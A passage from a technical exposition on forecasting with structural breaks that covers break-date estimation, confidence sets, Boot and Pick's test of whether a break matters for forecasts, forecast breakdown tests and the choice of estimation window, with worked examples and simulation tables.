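The same remedies become risky when a forecaster tests many series. If a forecaster tests twenty stable, independent series at a true size of 5 percent, the chance of at least one false break is 64 percent, and at 10 percent it is 88 percent. Trying several starting dates or several tests on one series also raises the chance of a false break, but by less because the results are correlated.

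The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For twenty series, the level becomes 0.25 percent and the long-sample critical value rises to 1.83. With 20 observations, a mid-sample step must then reach 2.8 standard deviations to be detectable. With 12 observations, the statistic cannot exceed 1.66, so the test cannot find a break in any series. Small-sample critical values restore some of the lost power, but a short sample cannot protect well against both missed and false breaks.

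Tests at such strict levels also depend on the far tails of the error distribution, where the normal approximation is worst. In El-Shagi and Giesen's simulations with an error kurtosis of 10.9, the OLS-CUSUM test rejected 3.1 percent of the time at a nominal 1 percent level. The relative excess was smaller at the 5 percent level. The false rejections that Krämer and Sibbertsen found under long memory matter less here because they are rarer in short samples.

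To screen many short rainfall records, Leander and Buishand ran four tests on each at the 1 percent level and treated a record as homogeneous if at most one test rejected homogeneity. 13 of 23 records passed for 1946 to 1998, but only 6 of 18 for 1928 to 1998. Requiring two rejections reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the tests were independent, because all four statistics come from the same annual values and a chance run of wet years can raise several of them together. A documented cause is stronger evidence of a break than agreement between tests. At Charleville in France, the tests placed a change around 1940, and the station's records show a move to another site at that time.

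## Estimating when the break happened

At Charleville, the station's records gave a date for the change. Most series have no such record, and a CUSUM rejection does not provide the date, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the data.

Suppose the mean rises by 0.8σ after observation 100 of 200. If we ignore noise and treat σ as known, the recursive CUSUM path leaves its 5 percent band at about observation 153. The OLS-CUSUM path crosses its boundary at about observation 48, before the break, because the break also shifts the earlier OLS residuals.

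The peak of the OLS path is a better estimate of the break date than either crossing, and in the worked series it falls at the true date, 8. The standard method refines this use of the peak.

### Least squares with one break

Bai (1997) established the properties of the least-squares estimator of the break date. For each candidate date, the forecaster fits one regression to the data up to that date and another to the data after it, then adds their sums of squared residuals. The estimate is the date with the smallest total.

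In the worked series, the total is 13.2 for a split after observation 7, 6.0 after observation 8 and 8.2 after observation 9. No other split gives less than 17.6, so the estimated date is 8. In the mean-only model, each total equals

30 − Sₜ² ÷ [t(n − t)/n]

where 30 is the sum of squares without a break and Sₜ is the running total of OLS residuals. The least-squares date is therefore also the date with the largest Wald statistic, which adjusts the height of the CUSUM path for the date.

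Least squares can also date breaks that the CUSUM path does not show. In the noiseless example where only the slope changed, a split after observation 8 fits both parts of the series perfectly, so the sum of squared residuals is zero.

Estimating when the error variance changed requires a different regression. *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series* (Altansukh and Osborn, 2021) first allows for any break in the coefficients. It then multiplies the absolute residuals by √(π/2), which makes their average equal the error standard deviation σ when the errors are normal, and looks for a break in the mean of the result. It uses absolute values because squares are more sensitive to non-normal errors.

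### Several breaks

With several breaks, the forecaster looks for the set of dates that gives the smallest total sum of squared residuals. A sample of 200 observations has about 1.3 million possible sets of three break dates. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, who extended the method to several breaks in 1998, showed in a later paper how to avoid trying them all. The computer first finds the sum of squared residuals for every possible segment, at most about 20,000 of them. It then adds one break at a time, which works because the best split with two breaks must consist of a last segment and the best one-break split of everything before it.

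The total almost always falls when the forecaster adds a break, even a spurious one. In the worked series, if a segment can be a single observation, the best second break isolates the 5 at observation 9 and lowers the total from 6.0 to 4.7. One safeguard is a minimum segment length, commonly 15 percent of the sample. This prevents the procedure from fitting single outliers, but it also rules out break dates in the last 15 percent.

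The forecaster must also choose the number of breaks. In the sequential approach, they first test for one break against none. If the test rejects, they split the sample at the estimated date and test each part for a further break, using higher critical values because there are now two parts to search. In the worked series, the first sup-Wald statistic is 40 and the largest in either part is 4.0, so the procedure stops at one break. This approach can stop too soon when two breaks offset each other, as when a mean rises and later returns to its old level. Bai and Perron therefore advise starting with the UDmax test.

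The alternative is an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The Schwarz criterion for m breaks in the mean is

n ln(SSE/n) + (2m + 1) ln n

because there are m + 1 means and m dates to estimate. For the worked series it is 13.5 with no break, −0.9 with one and 1.1 with two, so the smallest value again points to one break. Like the CUSUM tests, the criterion tends to find too many breaks when the regression leaves autocorrelation in the errors.

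### Why the date is uncertain

Suppose the two means are known and differ by d, and the forecaster places the break k observations too late. Each of those k observations is compared with the wrong mean, which raises its squared residual by d² on average, with a standard deviation of 2dσ. The total rises by kd² on average, with a standard deviation of 2dσ√k. The average increase reaches twice its standard deviation only when k reaches 16(σ/d)², which is 16 observations when d = σ.

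Sample length does not appear in this calculation because only observations near the break help locate it. A longer sample makes the *break fraction* more precise, because an error of ten observations is a smaller share of the sample, but the error in the *break date* stays about the same. Sampling more often does not help either. Eo and Morley (2015), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, point out that a confidence interval should contain three times as many periods in monthly data as in quarterly data, and so cover the same calendar time.

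Bai's 95 percent interval for the break date extends about 11(σ/d)² observations, plus one for rounding, on each side of the estimate, where d is the size of the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the worked series, d is 3 and σ² is 0.6, so the interval runs from observation 7 to observation 9. For a shift of 0.5σ, it would extend about 45 observations each way.

These intervals rely on an approximation in which the break may shrink as the sample grows, but slowly enough that a test is certain to detect it eventually. In *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break* (2004, journal version 2007), Elliott and Müller studied smaller breaks that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which even the best test has limited power to detect. Because no method can establish for certain that such a break exists, none can locate it consistently, and even the break fraction remains uncertain.

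Their simulations of 100 observations, with a mean shift halfway through, show how this affects the 95 percent intervals. Coverage is the share of samples whose interval contains the true date, and length is the average number of dates in the interval.

| Shift | Nyblom test finds a break | Coverage, Bai | Length, Bai | Coverage, Elliott–Müller | Length, Elliott–Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
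| 0.4σ | 43% | 70% | 54 | 95% | 78 |
| 0.8σ | 95% | 89% | 32 | 95% | 42 |
| 1.2σ | 100% | 94% | 16 | 95% | 22 |
| 1.6σ | 100% | 96% | 10 | 95% | 15 |

A test can thus detect a break almost every time while Bai's interval still misses the break's date too often. Elliott and Müller calculate that, with 180 quarters of US GDP data, the annual growth rate would have to shift by more than 3.5 percentage points for Bai's interval to be reasonably accurate. Few economies experience lasting shifts that large.

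The estimated break date is also unreliable when the break is small. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (Casini and Perron, 2018) shows that the estimate's distribution can have two or three peaks, some of them near the ends of the sample instead of the true date. In one of the paper's simulated samples of 100 observations, the estimated date was 70, and the 95 percent confidence set contained every date except 13 to 17.

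### Confidence sets that allow for small breaks

Elliott and Müller build their confidence set by testing every candidate date. For each one, the forecaster fits a regression with a break at that date and applies a version of Nyblom's test to the residuals on each side. If the true break is elsewhere, one side still contains it, and the sum of the two statistics tends to be large. The 95 percent set contains every date for which the sum is below 0.745, the critical value when one coefficient changes.

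This confidence set has the right coverage for a break of any size. It may consist of separate intervals, because dates in different parts of the sample may both be plausible. It can also be empty, which suggests more than one break. If there is no break, it will usually include most dates. Its drawbacks are that it is long and allows for only one break.

Eo and Morley instead compare how well each candidate date fits the data. In a mean-only model with constant variance, the statistic for date t is n ln(SSEₜ/SSE_min), where SSEₜ is the sum of squared errors for a split after t and SSE_min is the smallest such sum. The 95 percent set contains the dates with a statistic of at most 7.35. In the worked series, the statistic is 0 for date 8, 3.8 for date 9 and 9.5 for date 7, so the set is {8, 9}.

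In long samples, the expected length of Eo and Morley's set is about 12(σ/d)², compared with 22(σ/d)² for Bai's interval. Bai's interval depends only on the estimated date, the size of the break and the variance. Eo and Morley's set uses the model's fit at every possible break date, so it is shorter when the observations around the break happen to show the shift clearly. In simulations with 500 observations and a shift of about one standard deviation, the average lengths were 14 dates for Eo and Morley's set, 23 for Bai's interval and 43 for Elliott and Müller's set. Eo and Morley's method also handles several breaks by testing one date at a time while holding the others at their estimates.

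Eo and Morley's 95 percent confidence set for the date of the Great Moderation is about half as long as the interval from the older approach. They take this as support for an abrupt change in the mid-1980s rather than a gradual decline in volatility.

Short samples remain difficult for every method. *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* (2022) includes simulations with only 20 observations. For a mid-sample shift of one standard deviation, the least-squares interval contained the true date 75 percent of the time and the likelihood-ratio set 92 percent, but the latter contained 63 percent of the sample on average. The likelihood-ratio set is the better default because it reflects this uncertainty and is only moderately longer. Casini and Perron's method is nearly as good for a single break. In *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about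 the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018), its sets are only slightly longer than Bai's and have much better coverage when the break is small.

Software usually reports the coefficients before and after the break with standard errors that treat the estimated break date as the true one. *sysbreak* (2026), which describes an R package for breaks in systems of equations, justifies this on the grounds that the estimated break fraction converges so much faster than the coefficients that its error does not affect their large-sample distribution. This argument requires a break large enough to date, so the standard errors are too small when the break is small. Whether to model a small break is a separate decision that depends on the forecast.

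### Breaks near the end of the sample

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, simulated 5,000 samples for each of several kinds of break. They estimated the break dates using Bai and Perron's method with the Schwarz criterion, allowing at most three breaks, at least ten observations apart. In one design, a predictor's effect doubled after observation 75 of 100, and the estimated date averaged 62. When the same break came after observation 100 of 200, the average was 98 to 99.

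The average date of 62 probably reflects both misdated breaks and missed ones. The average was close to zero in designs without a break in the coefficients, which suggests that samples where the method found no break counted as zero. If the method had dated the break perfectly in five out of six samples and missed it in the sixth, the average would also have been about 62.

In the simulations in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, Otto and Breitung estimate a break date in every sample, so dating doesn't depend on detection. They compare least squares with their own estimator, which uses the recursive residuals. For each m, their estimator adds up the last m residuals and divides by √m. It then picks the m with the largest absolute result and dates the start of the new regime to the first of those m residuals. While the sum includes only post-break residuals, it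 grows faster than √m. Pre-break residuals average zero, so once m is large enough to include them, the sum stops growing while √m keeps rising.

In the worked series, the results for m = 3, 4 and 5 are 4.60, 4.92 and 4.40. The largest is at m = 4, so the new regime covers the last four observations, starting at observation 9, and the break date is again 8.

The table shows Otto and Breitung's results for 100 observations and a mean shift of 0.8σ, converted into dates. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in observations.

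| True date | Average estimate, least squares | Average estimate, backward CUSUM | Typical error, least squares | Typical error, backward CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 47 | 11 | 14 |
| 80 | 76 | 77 | 18 | 15 |
| 90 | 77 | 84 | 30 | 19 |
| 95 | 70 | 85 | 43 | 24 |

Least squares is more accurate for breaks in the middle of the sample, and the backward estimator is more accurate for breaks about 80 percent of the way through or later. When only five observations follow the break, chance patterns elsewhere in the sample often fit better than the real change, so the least-squares estimate is on average 25 observations too early. The backward estimate is on average 10 too early. A forecaster who starts the estimation window just after the estimated date of a late break will therefore often include data from the old regime.

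### Reporting a window of dates

All these methods start from a single best date. A Bayesian forecaster can instead give each date a probability. Suppose the worked series has exactly one break in its mean and that, before seeing the data, the forecaster considers every date equally likely and has no information about the means or the variance. The probability is then 79 percent for date 8, 18 percent for date 9 and 3 percent for all other dates combined.

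Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, extend this idea to an unknown number of breaks in many short series. Their regression contains a step variable for nearly every date in every series, equal to 0 before that date and 1 from then on. Each step has a prior probability of 0.5 of belonging in the model. The prior distribution for the size of an included step gives almost no weight to values near zero, which makes the model less likely to include tiny, spurious breaks.

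Steps at neighbouring dates differ in only one observation, so it is rarely possible to tell them apart from the data. Konrad and colleagues prove that their method cannot reliably recover the exact dates of breaks of a fixed size, even in long samples, but can recover short windows around them. They therefore also calculate the probability that at least one break falls within a window. That probability can only rise as the window widens, so they require a higher probability for wider windows. By default, they report a single date if its probability exceeds 0.5, a two-period window above 0.67 and a three-period window above 0.83. They never report a single window of four or more periods. This approach suits gradual changes because the evidence for them is spread over several neighbouring dates.

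In simulations with ten series of 30 observations, the method performed about as well as the leading non-Bayesian alternative when breaks were rare, and clearly better when most series had one or two. When breaks were frequent, more than half of its false detections at most break sizes were one period away from a true break.

Konrad and colleagues also applied the method to road transport emissions in 15 European countries from 1995 to 2018. It detected most of the large reductions that an earlier study had found, as well as declines in France between 2002 and 2005 and in Italy between 2007 and 2010, where neighbouring windows overlap. They link the French decline to a climate plan signed in 2004 and fuel-consumption labels for new cars, but rightly avoid strong causal claims, because most governments will have introduced some transport measure in any four-year period.

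## Deciding whether a break matters for the forecast

Discarding the data before an estimated break date can make a forecast worse, because fewer observations make the coefficient estimates noisier. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether the coefficients changed and whether allowing for the change would improve the forecast.

### The trade-off for a mean

Suppose the mean rises by d at break fraction τ in a sample of n observations. The errors are uncorrelated with variance σ², and the forecaster knows the break date. The full-sample mean gives the old regime a weight of τ, so on average it falls short of the new mean by τd. Its sampling variance is σ²/n. The post-break mean has no bias, but it uses only n(1 − τ) observations, so its variance is σ²/(n(1 − τ)). The next observation adds its own variance, σ², in both cases. The MSFEs are therefore

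full sample: τ²d² + σ²/n + σ²

post-break data: σ²/(n(1 − τ)) + σ²

Setting them equal and rearranging gives

ζ = nτ(1 − τ)d²/σ² = 1

The full sample gives the better forecast when ζ is below 1, even though it includes data from the old regime, and the post-break data give the better forecast when ζ is above 1. The critical break size is the value of d at which ζ equals 1.

The square root of ζ is the shift divided by the standard error of the estimated difference between the two means. The critical break therefore equals one standard error, which is too small to detect reliably. A Chow test at the true date would reject stability only 17 percent of the time.

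In the worked series, n is 12, τ is 2/3 and the error variance is 0.6, so the critical break size is √(0.6/2.667) = 0.47. The actual shift is 3, so ζ is 40. The full-sample mean has an MSFE of 4.65, compared with 0.75 for the mean of the last four observations.

Using only the last four observations, and discarding the first eight, would raise the MSFE by at most 15 percent. This increase, from 0.65 to 0.75, would occur if the mean had not changed at all. Ignoring a break can raise the MSFE without limit, because the increase grows with the square of the shift.

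Even a break well above the critical size may increase the forecast error only slightly. With 120 observations and a mid-sample shift of half a standard deviation, ζ is 7.5, but the full-sample MSFE is only about 5 percent higher than the post-break MSFE. Most of the forecast error comes from the noise in the next observation, which neither choice of data can reduce.

### When the forecast uses predictors

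In a regression with predictors, the effect of a break on the forecast depends on the values the predictors take when the forecaster makes it. The general formula is

ζ = nτ(1 − τ)[x′(β₂ − β₁)]² / (x′Vx)

where x is the list of predictor values for the forecast (with a 1 for the intercept), β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients before and after the break, and V is n times the variance matrix of the full-sample coefficient estimates. The numerator measures how far the break moves the forecast, and the denominator measures how noisy the forecast is because the coefficients are estimates.

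Suppose the intercept rises by 1 and the slope on a single predictor falls by 1. If the predictor is 1 at the time of the forecast, the two changes cancel and the forecast stays the same. If the predictor is 3, the forecast falls by 2. A break that doesn't affect the forecast this quarter can therefore affect it next quarter. A sup-Wald test on both coefficients gives the same result in both quarters, apart from the effect of one more observation, because it tests only whether the coefficients changed.

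### Boot and Pick's test

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, test the null hypothesis that the full sample and the post-break data give equally accurate forecasts. This hypothesis allows for a small break. Dette and Wied's test also allows for one, but the analyst has to choose the largest change to ignore. In Boot and Pick's test, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) determines that threshold, which depends on the break date.

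If the forecaster knows the break date, the test statistic is ζ with estimates in place of the unknown coefficients and variances. Under the null hypothesis it follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, the distribution of the square of a normal variable whose mean is 1 instead of 0. Its 5 percent critical value is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for a test of no break. In the mean-only model, the estimated shift must therefore be more than about 2.65 standard errors from zero for the test to reject, instead of 1.96.

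When the date is unknown, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the statistic at every candidate date in the middle 70 percent of the sample. The largest value is the test statistic, and its date is the estimated break date.
2. For each possible true date, simulate forecasts that use the data after the *estimated* date, and find the break size at which they are as accurate as full-sample forecasts.
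3. Simulate the largest statistic for a break of that size at that date, and take the value that it exceeds 5 percent of the time as the critical value.
4. Compare the statistic from the first step with the critical value for the estimated date.

Boot and Pick publish the simulation results, so a forecaster only needs to do the first and last steps. The table gives some of their values. Its last two columns convert the critical break sizes into error standard deviations for a mean-only model with 120 observations.

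| Break fraction | Critical size, in standard errors | 5% critical value | Critical shift, date estimated | Critical shift, date known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.99 | 23.71 | 0.76σ | 0.26σ |
| 0.30 | 2.41 | 19.95 | 0.48σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.50 | 1.95 | 16.74 | 0.36σ | 0.18σ |
| 0.70 | 1.54 | 14.02 | 0.31σ | 0.20σ |
| 0.85 | 1.18 | 11.37 | 0.30σ | 0.26σ |

When the break date is known, the critical size is one standard error wherever the break falls. Estimating the date raises the critical size because the forecaster may start the estimation window at the wrong date. The increase is largest for early breaks. The search excludes the first 15 percent of dates, so the estimated date of an early break tends to be too late. The forecaster then discards post-break data, which adds noise without reducing bias. For a late break, the estimated date tends to be too early, so the window includes pre-break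 observations. These add bias but also reduce noise, which helps when the post-break sample is short.

The ordinary sup-Wald test has a critical value of 8.85 in the original 1993 table (8.68 after a later correction), wherever the break falls. A largest statistic of 12 at mid-sample is significant evidence of a break, but not of one large enough to justify discarding the earlier data. In the worked series the statistic is 40 at a break fraction of two thirds, where the critical value for discarding the earlier data is between 14 and 15, so the post-break mean is the better forecast. With twelve observations, the long-sample critical value is only a rough guide.

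Using the critical value for an estimated break date could distort the size of the test. Boot and Pick prove that the distortion disappears as the significance level approaches zero, because rejections then occur only when the estimated date is close to the true one. At a nominal 5 percent, the test's simulated size is between 3 and 7 percent, depending on the break date. A second version of the statistic, which subtracts the critical break size at the estimated date, keeps the size between 4 and 6 percent.

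The test requires strong evidence before data is discarded, so it misses many breaks that are worth modelling. In simulations with 120 observations and no autocorrelation, it rejected 17 to 22 percent of the time when the break was one standard error above the critical size, and 43 to 53 percent of the time when it was two above. In strongly autocorrelated series of the same length, with a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous value, it rejected up to 10 percent of the time when the break was exactly the critical size. A forecaster who worries more about missing a large break than about some extra noise could reasonably choose a higher significance level.

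The forecaster can also average the two forecasts instead of choosing between them. If the date and size of the break were known, the best weight on the full-sample forecast would be 1/(1 + ζ). In practice, the test statistic replaces ζ. For the worked series, the weight is 1/41 and the combined forecast is 5.95. In Boot and Pick's simulations, the combined forecast was more accurate than the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates. But it was more accurate than the full-sample forecast only when the break was fairly large, at least 2.81 standard errors for an early break and 1.03 for a late one.

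### How often breaks matter in US data

Boot and Pick applied the test to 130 monthly US series from the FRED-MD database, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. They forecast each series one month ahead from July 1970 to October 2015, using the previous 120 months of data, and tested for a break in the intercept at the 5 percent level. The regressions contained either one or six lags of the series.

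With one lag, the sup-Wald test found a break in 21.9 percent of the estimation windows, and Boot and Pick's test, which looks for breaks that matter for forecasting, found one in 10.2 percent. With six lags, the shares were 11.4 and 3.7 percent. Breaks that matter for forecasting were thus about a third to a half as common as breaks in general. Stock market and price series had hardly any, while some labor market and consumption series had one in up to 70 percent of windows.

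Around 2009, both tests found breaks in a similar number of series. From 2010, the number of relevant breaks fell sharply, but the sup-Wald test kept finding many breaks. As the window rolled forward, the changes of the financial crisis moved towards the start of the window. Boot and Pick explain that a break there is less likely to matter, and that the sup-Wald test does not take this into account.

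A higher critical value always produces fewer rejections, so forecast accuracy is better evidence than the number of rejections. Boot and Pick used each test to choose between the post-break data and the full window. Forecasts based on their test had an MSFE that was on average 5.2 percent lower than those based on the sup-Wald test with one lag, and 7.1 percent lower with six lags. The largest gains were for interest rates and exchange rates, at 12 and 15 percent. These averages exclude windows in which no test found a break, where all the forecasts are the same, so the gain over all windows is much smaller.

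Boot and Pick's *Online appendix* (2019) uses a 240-month window. The sup-Wald test again found at least twice as many breaks, but the average gains shrank to 1.4 and 2.8 percent, and forecasts got worse in a few categories. All these figures compare two rules for deciding when to discard data, so they do not show whether either rule beats always using the full window.

### Stable coefficients and unstable forecasts

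Rossi argues, with four examples, that breaks in the coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance.

A forecast's accuracy can stay the same even when the relationship between the outcome and a predictor changes. For example, suppose the outcome y depends on a predictor x with a coefficient β that changes over time, but the forecaster ignores x and always predicts zero. The expected squared error is the error variance plus β² times the variance of x. If the variance of x is 1, and β rises from 0 to 1 while the error variance falls from 2 to 1, the expected squared error is 2 both before and after the change.

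Another example compares a regression estimated on a rolling window with a forecast of zero. Suppose x is always 1, the error variance is 1, the window has ten observations, and β has averaged 0.5 over the window. If the next β is 0.35, the regression forecast has a bias of 0.15 and a sampling variance of 0.1, so its expected squared error is 0.15² + 0.1 + 1 = 1.1225. The forecast of zero has an expected squared error of 0.35² + 1, which is also 1.1225. If β keeps following the path that makes the two errors equal, it can change without affecting the forecasts' relative accuracy.

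The other two examples keep β constant, so a test for a break in β would correctly find none in either. With β and the error variance both equal to 1, a rise in the variance of x from 1 to 4 raises the expected squared error of the zero forecast from 2 to 5. A model that uses x with the correct coefficient has an expected squared error of 1 throughout, so its advantage over a forecast of the past mean grows.

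Rossi concludes that someone interested in forecasting performance should evaluate the forecasts with methods that allow performance to vary over time, rather than test for breaks in the coefficients. The examples with constant coefficients strongly support using such methods, because changes in the volatility of economic variables are common. The examples with changing coefficients are weaker because they require one change to offset another almost exactly, which is possible but unlikely to last.

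A forecaster can also miss a chance to improve a model whose performance is stable. In the first example, x became useful when β rose to 1, and a forecaster who started using it could have cut the expected squared error from 2 to 1. The record of past forecasts would not have shown this, but a test on the coefficient could have.

### Testing the forecasts themselves

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, developed a test for forecast breakdowns, which they define as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. The forecaster estimates the model on the first m observations and calculates the average squared residual. Subtracting this average from each later squared forecast error gives the "surprise loss". If the model is reliable, the surprise losses should average about zero.

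In the worked series, the mean of the first eight observations is 3, with an average squared residual of 0.5. If a forecaster keeps predicting 3, the next four squared errors are 4, 16, 9 and 9. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives surprise losses of 3.5, 15.5, 8.5 and 8.5, which average 9.

The test statistic is the average times the square root of the number of forecasts, divided by an estimated standard deviation. If the losses are uncorrelated and the estimation window is fixed, the variance is the variance of the out-of-sample squared errors, here 18.25, times 1 + 4/8 to allow for the uncertainty of the in-sample average. The statistic is 2 × 9/√27.4 = 3.4, well above the one-sided 5 percent critical value of 1.645, but four forecasts are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

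Even without a break, squared forecast errors exceed squared residuals by about 2σ²k/m on average, where σ² is the error variance, k is the number of coefficients, and m is the number of observations used to estimate them. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this gap, which matters when m is small.

The forecast breakdown test responds to a rise in the error variance, which most coefficient tests are not designed to find, and it is robust to changes in the predictors. In one set of simulations that used the actual US unemployment rate as the predictor, the qLL test rejected stability in every sample even though the coefficients were constant. The forecast breakdown test rejected at close to its nominal rate in large samples.

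However, the test uses squared errors, so it had less power than the qLL test against a single lasting shift in the mean. A shift of 0.3σ raises the expected squared error by only 0.09σ², or 9 percent, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

The forecaster also has to choose where the estimation sample ends. *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) shows that with a fixed estimation window, the test is equivalent to a test for a change in the average loss at the date the sample ends, so it loses power if performance changed at a different date. The paper's double sup-Wald test searches the out-of-sample losses for a change at any date, repeats this for a range of estimation samples, and keeps the largest statistic.

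A fixed window is recommended for detecting changes, even though a rolling or growing window usually forecasts better when there are breaks. A model re-estimated on new data adapts to the break, so its later errors shrink and the break becomes harder to detect.

Related tests measure forecast performance over shorter periods. Rossi examines two-quarters-ahead inflation forecasts from the Federal Reserve and from a survey of professional forecasters. The forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test on the whole sample detects no bias, with p-values of about 0.8, because the errors cancel. A test that uses rolling windows and keeps the largest statistic rejects unbiasedness for both sets of forecasts.

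A similar test by Giacomini and Rossi compares two models over time. But in *Improved tests for forecast comparisons in the presence of instabilities*, Martins and Perron (2016) found that its power can be low and may not rise as the difference between the models grows. They recommend applying the sup-Wald or UDmax test to the differences between the models' losses.

#### What to do after a breakdown

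A rise in the error variance alone can cause a forecast breakdown without changing the best point forecast under squared error. The test cannot distinguish this case from a change in the coefficients, so a breakdown does not by itself mean that the forecaster should change the model.

The evidence for a breakdown can also depend on the data. Giacomini and Rossi tested forecasts of US inflation from a Phillips curve, a model that uses unemployment to predict inflation. With the data available when each forecast would have been made, they found strong evidence of a breakdown at a one-year horizon and little at shorter horizons. With later, revised data, they found some evidence at one month and none at longer horizons. The two data sets also covered different periods, so revisions may not be the only reason for the difference.

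### What coefficient tests are still good for

A coefficient test can help explain a forecast breakdown. If the sup-Wald test detects a break in the coefficients near the time the forecasts got worse, re-estimating the model may help. If only the CUSUM of squares test rejects, a change in the error variance is more likely, though a shift in the mean can also cause that rejection.

Coefficient tests use the whole sample. A forecast breakdown test needs a record of past forecasts, so a forecaster with forty observations has to hold some of them back to create one. Boot and Pick's test, which starts from the ordinary Wald statistic, also avoids holding back data.

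Some questions are about the coefficients themselves. A central bank may want to know whether inflation still responds to unemployment as it used to, even if its forecasts are no worse than before. Rossi cites the econometrician Francis Diebold's argument that tests on the full sample may be better for such questions, because comparing forecasts can lose statistical power.

A forecaster can use a coefficient test to look for a change and Boot and Pick's test to decide whether to act on it. A forecaster who has a record of past forecasts can also use the breakdown test to check for problems outside the coefficients.

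### Shifts in the long-run mean

Some coefficient changes do much more damage than others. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded that the most harmful breaks are location shifts, which are changes in the long-run mean of a series. A model in which the series returns gradually to its mean shows why:

yₜ = μ + ρ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

Here μ is the long-run mean and ρ is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next period.

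Suppose μ changes to μ* and the forecaster keeps using the old value. The forecast h periods ahead is then wrong on average by

(1 − ρʰ)(μ* − μ)

If μ rises from 3 to 6 and ρ is 0.5, the forecast is 1.5 too low one period ahead and 2.8 too low four periods ahead. The forecasts stay too low until the forecaster changes the model.

Now suppose μ stays at 3 and ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The one-period forecast is wrong by 0.3 times the current deviation from the mean. When y is 4, the forecast is 0.3 too low, and when y is 2, it is 0.3 too high. These errors cancel over time, and they are small unless the series is far from its mean.

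A break is a location shift if it changes the long-run mean, whichever coefficient changed. Written as an ordinary regression, the model has an intercept of (1 − ρ)μ, which is 1.5 when μ is 3 and ρ is 0.5. If ρ rises to 0.8 while this intercept stays at 1.5, the long-run mean rises to 1.5/0.2 = 7.5, so this slope break is also a location shift.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, add that a badly specified model alone rarely causes forecast failure. A model that leaves out a relevant variable makes larger errors than necessary, but it also makes them in the estimation sample, so its forecasts are about as accurate as its past fit suggests as long as the relationships in the data hold. But if the mean of the missing variable shifts, the forecasts start to be consistently too high or too low.

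The orthogonality problem of the CUSUM tests is less serious for forecasters because the slope changes those tests miss do not make forecasts wrong on average. These changes can still cause a large error when the predictor is far from its usual value, so a forecaster who mainly cares about unusual periods needs a test that also covers the slopes.

### Breaks after the forecast date

So far, the break has happened before the forecaster makes the forecast, so the data contain some evidence of it. If it happens afterwards, the best choice of data cannot help. Suppose the forecaster averages the last w observations, all from the old regime, and the mean then shifts by d. The MSFE is

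d² + σ²/w + σ²

The window length affects only the middle term. At observation 8 of the worked series, just before the mean rises from 3 to 6, a forecaster can average anywhere from one to eight of the latest observations, and the resulting forecasts all lie between 3.0 and 3.3. The MSFE is 9.68 with all eight observations and 9.75 with the last four. The longer window is slightly better because it reduces the noise more, and neither window can reduce the bias.

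No test on the eight observations could have predicted the break, because the relationship had been stable up to that point. Boot and Pick's test and the sup-Wald test can only detect breaks in past data.

The forecaster can widen the forecast interval to allow for the risk of future breaks. Rossi describes a method by Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann that uses past breaks in a series to estimate how often new ones are likely to occur and how large they may be. Suppose the worked series has a 2 percent chance each period that the mean shifts by 3, with a rise and a fall equally likely. This adds 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 to the forecast variance of about 0.6 and leaves the point forecast unchanged.

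Observation 9 is the first evidence from the new regime, so the best window for forecasting observation 10 may be different. But the large error at observation 9 is no reason to think that a shorter window would have worked better at observation 8.

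## Choosing how much data to estimate the model on

Forecasters who allow for a break usually start the estimation window right after it. Pesaran and Timmermann showed that keeping some of the data from before the break often gives a more accurate forecast, even when the forecaster knows the break date exactly.

### Why some old data can help

Take the layout of the worked series, with eight old observations, four new ones and an error variance of 0.6, but suppose the mean rose by only 0.5 instead of 3. That is just above the critical break size of 0.47. If the forecaster averages the four new observations and the last j old ones, the MSFE exceeds the unavoidable 0.6 by

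[j/(j + 4)]² × 0.5² + 0.6/(j + 4)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the average. Their sum is the added error.

| Old observations kept | Squared bias | Variance | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.050 | 0.161 |

The best window holds the last six observations, two of them from before the break. Adding the first old observation cuts the variance of the estimate by a fifth and raises the MSFE only slightly through bias, because the bias is small and is squared. Each further old observation adds more bias and reduces the variance by less. The gain is modest, with an MSFE of 0.728 for the best window, 0.750 for the new data only and 0.761 for all the data.

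With a shift of 3, a single old observation would raise the added error from 0.150 to 0.480, so the forecaster should keep none.

Pesaran and Timmermann derive a formula for the best share of old observations in the window. In the mean-only model with constant error variance it is

σ²/(2n₂d²)

where n₂ is the number of new observations and d is the shift. Here it gives 0.3. The share is larger when the break is small and when few observations have followed it. With the same shift of 0.5, the forecaster should keep three old observations if there are two new ones, but only one if there are eight.

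Old data are also more useful if the error variance rose at the break, because the old observations are then more precise, and less useful if it fell. With four new observations, adding one old observation increases the noise in the estimated mean if the old error variance was more than 2.25 times the new one, so it makes the forecast worse even if the mean never changed.

### Choosing a single window

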